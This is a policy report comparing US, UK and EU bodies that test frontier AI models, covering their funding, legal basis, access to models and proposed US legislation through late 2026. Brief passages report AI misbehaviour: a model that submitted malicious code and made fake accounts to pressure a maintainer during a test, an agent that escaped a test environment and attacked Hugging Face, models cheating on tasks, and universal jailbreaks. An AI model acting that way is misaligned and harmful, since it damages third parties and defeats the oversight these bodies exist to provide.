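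A pause could be justified, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities may help attackers choose their tools. But some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

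ABC News exaggerated in November when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. On 17 July NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The centre had finished the work 22 days after the model came out, fast enough to be useful. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The Chinese model would help a user develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. But it seemed to resist attempts to hijack it or trick it into breaking its rules better than other Chinese open models.

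In the autumn the centre also published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. So it still publishes research methods and has been able to report on at least one Chinese model. But the assessments the public lost matter more, because American companies make the most capable models. The halt also undercut the budget request in which the administration asked for $5 million for research and published evaluations and promised Congress a rising number of reports.

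### The export controls of June 2026

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Lutnick lifted the block after nearly three weeks, saying the company had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A government testing office exists to inform such decisions. The centre was part of the Commerce Department and appears to have tested one of the models only days before the block.

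Even so, Transformer found that the centre had been only "peripherally involved". Officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards. The main arguments were among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Politico* named seven officials who took part in early discussions, none of them from the centre. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

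The centre's results may have shaped the decision in ways that nobody made public, since a technical finding can influence a debate that its author takes no part in. But no law required anyone to ask for the centre's view, answer it or explain a decision to ignore it. The transport safety board, by contrast, has a legal right to a written answer.

In the safety reports they published with their models that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. These credits may understate the centre's work, because a company can't credit work that the government wants to keep private, and the centre may have reported flaws through other channels.

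Other parts of the government were also bypassing the centre. A national security memo in June discussed AI threats and named security officials but not CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Its named participants included the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security but not the centre. This omission may not mean much, since Commerce could bring in its own testers and most software flaws have nothing to do with evaluating AI models. The memo's omission is harder to explain, because the centre was told to test for AI threats to national security.

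The testing centre's work may also overlap with that of another office inside the Commerce Department. In March 2026 the department opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to promote exports. By July its chief technology officer wanted the new office to introduce AI companies to federal buyers as well, and described it as partly "evaluative", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. The plan was to do this with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, with which the testing centre already had an agreement to help evaluate AI products during procurement. The new office could find promising products and the testing centre could test them, but they would need to agree whose view prevails when a promising product does badly.

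### Reporting to the White House

Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the two men, according to CNA. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News in November, that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the centre still reported to NIST's director, who reported to the Commerce Secretary.

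Supporters of the arrangement think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June make this plausible, because the people who decided what to do about Anthropic's models were in or near the White House, and a testing office that reports there has a better chance of being heard before a decision. It may also obtain secret intelligence or settle disputes with other agencies more easily.

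Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings that embarrass the president or the technology industry. There is evidence to support this fear too. The White House had already removed one director, apparently for political reasons, had an announcement taken down and stopped a series of reports. Even if nobody altered a test result, companies and the public would have reason to wonder whether someone had. The transport safety board made the same argument about its own position in 1971.

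Both predictions could come true. A centre that reports to the White House may have more influence in private but less freedom to contradict the administration in public. Which matters more depends on the centre's purpose. If its main job is to warn the president, being close to the White House helps a lot. If companies, Congress and other countries are supposed to rely on its results, it needs to be able to publish unfavourable results for an American model.

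The reading that favours influence has one practical weakness. An informal link to powerful people lasts only while they stay in post and remain interested, and White House jobs change hands quickly. Cairncross lost his in November, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. His successor, Kirsten Davies, came from the Defense Department and has more technical experience, but the centre's staff have to build the relationship again. A month earlier, Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

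### Performance and its causes

The centre did well for its size on completed tasks. It tested dozens of models, maintained working relationships with the main developers and produced guidance that others can use. It did less well on the work that the public can see. It also failed to keep its leaders. ABC News reported other departures too, but without numbers they can't be compared with normal turnover in a small technical office.

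The centre has done least well at getting its findings used. Its best-documented chance to influence a major decision came in June 2026, and it seems to have had little effect. This could change, because the centre has a role in the White House's voluntary testing framework. It survived a change of government and kept more of its function than its names suggest. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. It survived despite three conditions that Lewis linked to a higher risk of closure: it had no statute, the new president came from a different party, and one party controlled both Congress and the White House. The last of these conditions ends in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

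Political conflict best explains the most visible failures. More money wouldn't have kept Burns in his job, and better coordination wouldn't have saved the published reports if the officials doing the coordinating wanted them stopped. NIST didn't cause either event. A statutory duty to publish might have made the reports harder to stop, and a fixed term might have protected a director, but these measures protect against the White House and have little to do with whether the host agency works mainly on AI.

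The small budget probably explains much of the centre's limited reach. An office with $10 million a year can't study every important model in depth, and it has few people to send to White House meetings while others carry on testing. The budget's short duration explains less, because Congress gave the same sum three years running and unspent money didn't expire. Yearly funding was mainly a problem when the centre tried to grow, because it had to ask for 34 posts in the spring and then wait through stopgap funding while the models it would test kept improving.

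Poor coordination is a partial explanation. Several offices had overlapping claims to AI testing, and the June executive order apparently added another. But a White House official also cited "coordination problems" as the reason for moving authority from Commerce to the White House, and an official on one side of a struggle over control has an interest in describing it that way. The White House could already settle any dispute between these agencies, and if the trouble had been mainly technical, Lutnick's invitation in April should have fixed most of it.

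Of the possible causes, the centre's placement inside NIST explains the least about its problems. NIST can be blamed for the centre's part-time acting director, and perhaps for slow spending on AI in 2025, but there is little sign that it took people or money from the centre to protect its older work. The conflict between promoting and testing American AI came from the Commerce Secretary's instructions, which he could also have given to a free-standing office in his department.

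### The case for keeping the centre at NIST

NIST's *Our Leadership Team* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency, which helps the centre get access to models. A model with its safeguards removed is a company's product at its most dangerous, and the company will probably hand it over more readily if the testers can't fine it. OpenAI, which has the most to lose from an aggressive tester, has lobbied for the centre to have more money and responsibility. This support is also a reason for caution, since companies may like the centre partly because it can't compel them to do anything.

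As a civilian agency, NIST can also share results more easily than the security agencies. Analysts quoted in the June report on the publishing halt doubted that the centre's findings would stay public if those agencies took greater control. Much of the centre's work, such as the draft guidance on uplift, also resembles what NIST has always done, which is to turn a vague property into something that different laboratories can measure in the same way. If two laboratories use different methods to measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, a government can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the models or the methods.

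The administration's request would cut the total budget of NIST, which hosts the centre, by 54% in fiscal 2027. Most of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but without them it is still about 28%. The centre relies on NIST's laboratories, contracts staff and computer systems, and could lose some of that support even while its own budget grows. Congress mostly ignored similar proposals for fiscal 2026, so the cuts may not happen.

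Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, which has supercomputers and long experience of classified work. Energy might well be a better place to test whether a model can help design a weapon. But its secretary serves the same president, and the removal of Burns and the halt to publication both came from the White House. A move would also take up the small staff's time, because they would need new computer systems and security arrangements, and perhaps new terms with every developer. They have already had to renegotiate their testing agreements once, to match the mission Lutnick gave them.

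## The UK institute and the EU AI Office compared

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has money, well-paid researchers and close links to the prime minister, but it has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. The EU AI Office can demand information, test models and impose fines through the European Commission, but in July 2026 its AI safety team had only 38 people. The US centre has much less money than UK AISI and none of the EU AI Office's powers.

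### From taskforce to institute

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in the spring of 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the first AI Safety Summit. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), explaining why he set it up.

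The AI Security Institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government". It has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior researchers have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the institute can reach the prime minister without going through its host department. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff up to £145,000, more than all but a few other British civil servants earn. About half of that was a special allowance on top of a civil-service salary.

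In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. He wanted the institute to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had hosted the institute, and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At least one official page still lists the Cabinet Office as its host.

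Neither change needed an act of Parliament, because the institute has no statutory basis. In 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as a directorate of DSIT, so it was legally part of the department. A minister could close it as easily as Burnham moved it. Yet it has survived a change of governing party, two changes of prime minister and the end of its host department.

This record is weaker evidence against the need for a statute than it looks. Lewis found that US agencies without a statute closed about twice as often as those with one, but closures were rare in both groups. Even if an agency's yearly risk of closure were 8%, twice the average Lewis found, it would have a 78% chance of lasting three years.

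### Four years of funding and a top-up

The UK government promised the institute £240 million in its 2025 spending review. Press reports, such as Mint's, often put this figure beside an annual budget of about £66 million, which can make the two look like separate sums. DSIT (2025) published the yearly plan.

| Financial year | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million |
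| 2027–28 | £60 million |
| 2028–29 | £60 million |
| 2029–30 | £60 million |

The £240 million therefore covers the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and the £66 million covers 2025–26. The plan cut the institute's annual cash funding by 9%, to £60 million, and then froze it. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices. DSIT intended the money to "maintain current operations". It called its figures a guide and kept the right to move funds between programmes.

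The plan covers four years because the institute's money comes from the research budget, which the Treasury counts as capital spending. The 2025 review set capital budgets for a year longer than day-to-day ones. The institute therefore pays its researchers from the kind of longer-term funding that the US Congress tends to reserve for things like construction.

Four years of level funding makes it easier to offer someone a three-year post, but it doesn't pay for new posts when AI companies release more models with more abilities to test. The government gave the institute an extra £120 million for growth in the October 2026 budget. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had called for an increase in funding in its budget submission, according to techUK's own summary.

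The Treasury hasn't made clear which years the £120 million covers, and a director needs to know this to plan permanent posts. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) specifies three years for a £23 million grant to another institute but gives no period for the £120 million. Spread over the three years to 2029–30, the extra money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. Spread over two years, it would double the budget to £120 million a year, which would then halve in 2029–30 unless the government found more money.

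In May 2026 The Star reported that £360 million of government money backed the institute. Although that equals £240 million plus £120 million, the article appeared five months before the increase, so the figure probably includes money from the institute's early years.

The same budget also included £165 million for work on AI and biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. These four allocations total £335 million, nearly three times the institute's increase.

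UK AISI already studies cyber misuse, biological risks and models that evade control, so its work touches all four. The division could be sensible if the institute tests models before release and the new unit responds when one causes problems afterwards. But an AI agent that escapes during a test would concern both, along with the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute, the cyber centre and the digital ministry would develop a joint response to such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Unless that plan names someone who can decide, Britain may create the split responsibility that its small, central institute had so far mostly avoided.

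### What the institute found and who used it

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

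Models had also become more capable. They completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier, and the length of the cyber tasks they could finish without human direction was doubling about every eight months. At that rate the length nearly triples in a year, so a yearly report on abilities is badly out of date before the next one appears.

The institute can also work much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test the model, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely, according to The Star.

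Among the users of the institute's work, developers' responses are the easiest to trace. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described vulnerabilities that the institute and the US centre had found in their systems. By February 2026 the institute had also found serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Testing bodies exist to get such weaknesses fixed, although only the developer can say whether its own staff would have found them in time.

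Other researchers use Inspect, the institute's free software for running model evaluations. The institute has also studied how models cheat on tasks by breaking rules or going beyond what they were asked to do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports the institute's finding that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

There is less evidence that the findings have changed ministers' decisions. The institute presented its trends report as information for decision-makers and made no policy recommendations. In October 2026 Narayan promised to consider stronger legal protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises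 greater safeguards*. The UK institute probably influences ministers in private, given Leung's second job, but unlike the US transport safety board it has no right to a public answer.

Good funding does not prevent operating errors either. In a July 2026 test that the institute ran with live internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

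### Access by permission

UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He added that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

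They faltered within weeks, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later in September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

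The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including meetings at the United Nations and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland.

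The institute lost access to some models in September and had it again in October because of decisions made in Washington and by two companies in California. Its budget, staff, host and mandate do not explain the change. A larger budget would have helped only by making the institute's results more valuable to the people who control the models.

A British law could help in some cases by requiring companies that sell models in Britain to let the institute test them. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. But if the US government forbade an American company to share a model, the company would face contradictory orders and might decide not to sell the model in Britain.

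### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the EU AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

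These powers legally belong to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. The Commission could rename or divide the office, but it would still have to enforce the Act until the EU's legislators changed the law. The Act doesn't guarantee enough staff to do this.

Reports of the office's staff numbers vary because they count different teams. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who gave a total of 145 people in six teams. The AI safety team has 38 and the regulation and compliance team has 34, which together make up about half of the office. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 in the unit that evaluates models.

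The other half of the office works on subjects including AI research, innovation and the use of AI in Europe. The office therefore both helps the European AI industry grow and polices its products, which is the kind of mixed mandate that Carrigan linked to poorer performance. The conflict is probably mild for now, because most of the leading developers are American. It would get worse if the office had to investigate France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models.

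The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work. AP said the office was already expanding by 38 people, but according to Soares the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The enforcement powers therefore took effect at least five months before the extra staff could start. If all 38 joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would grow by about half.

The AI Office may struggle to fill the posts. EU staff law fixes Commission salaries by grade, so the office can't make a researcher a special offer to compete with a developer's. UK AISI has more flexibility, although its allowances are also capped. The office gets some outside advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Part-time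 experts can advise on a test, but the office still needs its own staff to run it and defend the result in court.

Responsibility for enforcing the Act is also split. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. If a small German company builds a faulty chatbot on an American model, a German authority will deal with the chatbot and the AI Office with the model. They may first have to agree on which caused the fault. The office has opened a channel for companies to report the developers of the models they build on, which should reveal some of these cases.

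### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the office, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The confusion may have arisen because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

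In one set of requests, on safety and security, the office asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but didn't name them. She told Euractiv that others had received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

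The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks about copyright. The office's compliance team had 34 people, about one for each of these companies, and it had other work to do as well. Touzet argued that an office this small should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The copyright requests instead spread its work across many companies, although checking whether a company has published a document takes far less expertise than checking whether its safeguards work.

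The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The Commission also has reasons to hesitate to use its powers. Days before they took effect, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences, after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The Commission both decides fines under the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States, so an independent regulator might find it easier to ignore such a threat. Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other groups wrote to the Commission's leaders, urging them to use the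 new powers with confidence. Touzet expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

### Reaching a model before release

Developers don't need the office's approval to launch a model in Europe, and the AI Act gives the office no general right to test one beforehand. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for training computation, which can happen well before release. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also promise to send the office a report on each of the riskiest models, normally by the time it launches. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta hasn't, and Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

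The AI Office's best way to influence an unreleased model is through the developer's earlier models. A company that already sells a model in Europe has to answer questions about its security and testing practices, which usually apply to its next model too. This gives the office some influence over how the developer prepares a release, even if it never sees the new model in advance.

A developer that uses a model only inside the company is harder for the AI Office to regulate, and some of the problems in 2026 began with such internal use. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The office couldn't yet enforce the AI Act at the time. Even with its present powers, it would probably have learned of the danger only after the attack.

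The US government can also keep a model off the European market by blocking its export. The EU's main powers begin when a company offers a model on that market, so the AI Office would be unable to test the blocked model. Attackers could still use it against European companies.

### The three bodies side by side

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute | Part of the Commission, which must enforce the AI Act | No statute of its own, though its host has one |
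| Powers over developers | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines through the Commission | None |
| Money | £60 million a year to 2029–30, plus £120 million over unspecified years | Part of the Commission's yearly budget, within a seven-year framework | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance | Fewer than 93 permanent posts |
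| Host | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, since July 2026 | European Commission | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Access before release | By agreement, interrupted in September 2026 | No general right, but some notice and reports | By agreement |
| Survival | A change of governing party, two new prime ministers and the loss of its host department | A new Commission under the same president | A change of president and party, and two new names |

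The EU AI Office's budget is the hardest to compare because it pays for research and innovation as well as enforcement. Published comparisons of the British and American budgets also differ, with ratios ranging from about six to one to about eight to one.

The difference comes from the choice of British year and American total. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the institute's £66 million for 2025–26 is about $89 million, and its £60 million for 2026–27 is about $81 million. The American total for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan that the Institute for Progress counts.

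| British budget | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025–26) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026–27) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

"About eight" therefore leaves out the American loan, while "about six" includes it and uses the higher British figure. The lower ratio better reflects what the two bodies could spend in 2026, and the higher one better reflects the funding they could expect to receive again. Both ratios will soon be out of date. If the British increase covers three years and Congress approves the full $27 million for the US centre, the ratio will fall to about five. If Congress approves only the $11 million the centre would get without the increase, the ratio will rise to about twelve.

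Neither ratio measures how much testing the money buys. The British budget includes more than £15 million in grants that the institute can award to outside researchers, but leaves out its priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The American figure similarly leaves out NIST's laboratories.

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of efficiency, because a quick check of one ability and a month-long study of a whole model can each count as one. The American centre completed more than 40 evaluations in its first two and a half years, and UK AISI evaluated more than 30 models in its first two. By that count, they worked at about the same rate, although the American centre had a much smaller budget. This is only weak evidence that the American centre was more efficient.

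### What three cases can show

UK AISI has the best public record of the three so far. It tested Mythos within days and published the results, and developers credited it with finding flaws for them to fix. It also has the most money for testing, the longest spending plan, special pay and a host at the centre of government. Any of these advantages could explain its record. So could circumstances that nobody designed, such as a parliamentary system in which the government can usually pass its budget, or Britain being home to few of the companies whose models the institute criticises.

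With only three bodies to compare, coincidences are common. A feature that sets one body apart from the other two has a one in three chance of belonging to the best performer, even if it has no effect. Someone who lists a dozen such features should expect about four to belong to the best performer by chance.

More cases would help only if the possible causes varied independently across them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, including UK AISI and the EU's AI Act, and concluded that six cases could suggest patterns but couldn't establish causes. In that sample, the arrangements that dealt with the most capable AI also tended to have the weakest institutional design, so either could explain why they struggled. Comparing the three public bodies raises a similar problem, because the only one with legal powers is also the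 only one that belongs to a union of 27 countries.

Changes within a single body are more informative, since most of its other features stay the same. The clearest example is the interruption to UK AISI's access to models in September 2026. The institute's staff and budget stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the change. This is good evidence that money and talent don't secure access when another government objects, but they may be part of the reason the US government and the developers agreed to restore it.

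The EU will soon provide a similar test. The companies that received copyright requests had been under the same legal duty for a year, and the Commission had already asked many of them informally. If most now publish their training summaries, the new powers will be the most likely reason, because the duty and the office's staff have hardly changed. If they don't, the office will have to show that it is willing to impose a fine.

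The British and American testers both depend on voluntary access, lack their own statute, and test many of the same models. In April 2026 UK AISI published its findings on an American company's most dangerous model, and in June the White House told the US centre to stop publishing such assessments. The lack of a statute can't explain this difference, since it applies to both. The two governments differed on whether they wanted the results made public, and a future British government could also decide against publication.

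The UK's multi-year funding plan protected the institute's existing work but left it with slightly less money than before. To grow, the institute needed a new political decision, as the American centre does. The British government could make that decision in a single budget, while the US centre is still waiting for Congress. This advantage comes from how Britain passes budgets, so a longer appropriation wouldn't give it to an American agency.

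## Current proposals for frontier AI bodies

The US testing centre has no statute of its own, and members of both parties in Congress want to give it one. More ambitious proposals would make the centre several times larger, have an intelligence agency review models, set up a regulator funded by AI companies, endow an institute outside government, or have European countries build frontier AI together. All of these were still proposals as of 5 December 2026.

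### Putting the US centre into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. On 18 June he introduced H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

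The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of the bill before the House Science Committee, would have the Commerce Secretary establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security, test American and foreign systems, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. Developers would still choose whether to provide a model for testing, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. Most of the bill would write into law what NIST's existing AI centre already does.

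One new clause would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A guaranteed place in these discussions would be a real gain, because the centre played almost no part in the June 2026 decision to block Anthropic's models. However, no one would be required to respond to the director's advice.

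The rest of the bill would have done little about the centre's other problems that year. The Secretary would appoint the director without a fixed term, so the White House could still force a director out after four days. The director would be allowed, but not required, to publish evaluations, so officials could still stop the reports.

The bill would also keep information that developers give the centre confidential unless they agreed to its release, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate them. This should make companies more willing to cooperate, but it could also stop the government from acting on the centre's most important findings. If Anthropic had told the centre about a dangerous ability in one of its models, the Commerce Department might have been unable to base its export controls on that information.

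The bill doesn't settle whether NIST is the right host. It allows but doesn't require the Secretary to study moving the centre out of NIST, and the study would consider only other places within the Commerce Department. At the January hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the centre to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. This is close to what critics of general-purpose agencies fear, except that the pressure came from the White House rather than from NIST.

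The new law would expire five years after it took effect, so opponents could end it by blocking its renewal, without having to repeal it. If it lapsed, the centre might carry on under NIST's general powers, as it does now.

### Authorised sums and actual money

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. If it became law in December 2026, it would expire less than three months into the last of those years. More importantly, the authorisation itself wouldn't give the centre any money. The centre received $10 million in each of the last three years without an authorisation, and Congress could keep providing that amount if the bill passed. In the first year after BioShield's ten-year fund ended, Congress provided less than half of what an even yearly split of the authorised sum would have given.

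An authorised sum can also be too low. The administration has requested $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, more than the bill would authorise. Congress often waives its rules on such limits, so the bill wouldn't necessarily block the larger sum, but it would give opponents a procedural objection.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove the bill's limit of 15 technical experts on special pay, but withdrew both, Roll Call reported. The administration's budget request includes 34 new posts, so the limit on experts could cause problems in the first year. According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, Representative Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, also withdrew an amendment on repaying loans, presumably including the one to the centre. Meanwhile, the committee added to the centre's duties,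 telling it to assess how far AI systems are taking over AI research and to work on standards for AI agents and on explaining how models reach their outputs.

The committee left the figure at $20 million, although nobody defended it. The chairman, Brian Babin, thought the right sum might be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he wanted to authorise the centre in a way that would not "undermine future progress on the bill", according to his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. Obernolte's explanation was that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Neither man cited a formal spending ceiling. The most likely explanation is that a small number was easier to get through the House and both men hoped to raise it later.

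Affordability is a weak reason for the low figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies it covers. A $100 million centre would take about 0.12% of that. Funding it would still require new money or cuts elsewhere, and other parts of NIST already face proposed cuts.

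The bill, like any other that hasn't passed, will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and its supporters will have to start again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped at the time to combine them for a vote in December, but no such vote had been reported by 5 December. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Those majorities may help the centre's budget, because Lofgren said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, as FedScoop reported in July.

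The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act faces the same deadline. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 26 February, according to MeriTalk. It would establish the centre in law, expand NIST's authority to hire AI experts, set up AI testing sites at the national laboratories, create prize competitions and require federal science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets. A 2024 version passed committee by voice vote but never became law. The main objection to this design is its breadth, because testing frontier models would be one of many tasks, and prizes and datasets are much easier to present as achievements at a hearing.

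### Outside auditors and the Great American AI Act

The most generous congressional plan was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The three-year total would be $300 million, compared with $120 million over six years in H.R. 9363. Because the draft touched on the work of as many as eight House committees, Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills.

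The draft would also have imposed a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state regulation of how developers build AI models. This provision drew the strongest opposition. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that states had served as a "backstop" while Congress did nothing for two decades, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also objected. Including a small, popular agency like the testing centre in a large, disputed package puts it at risk from objections that have little to do with it.

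On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations.

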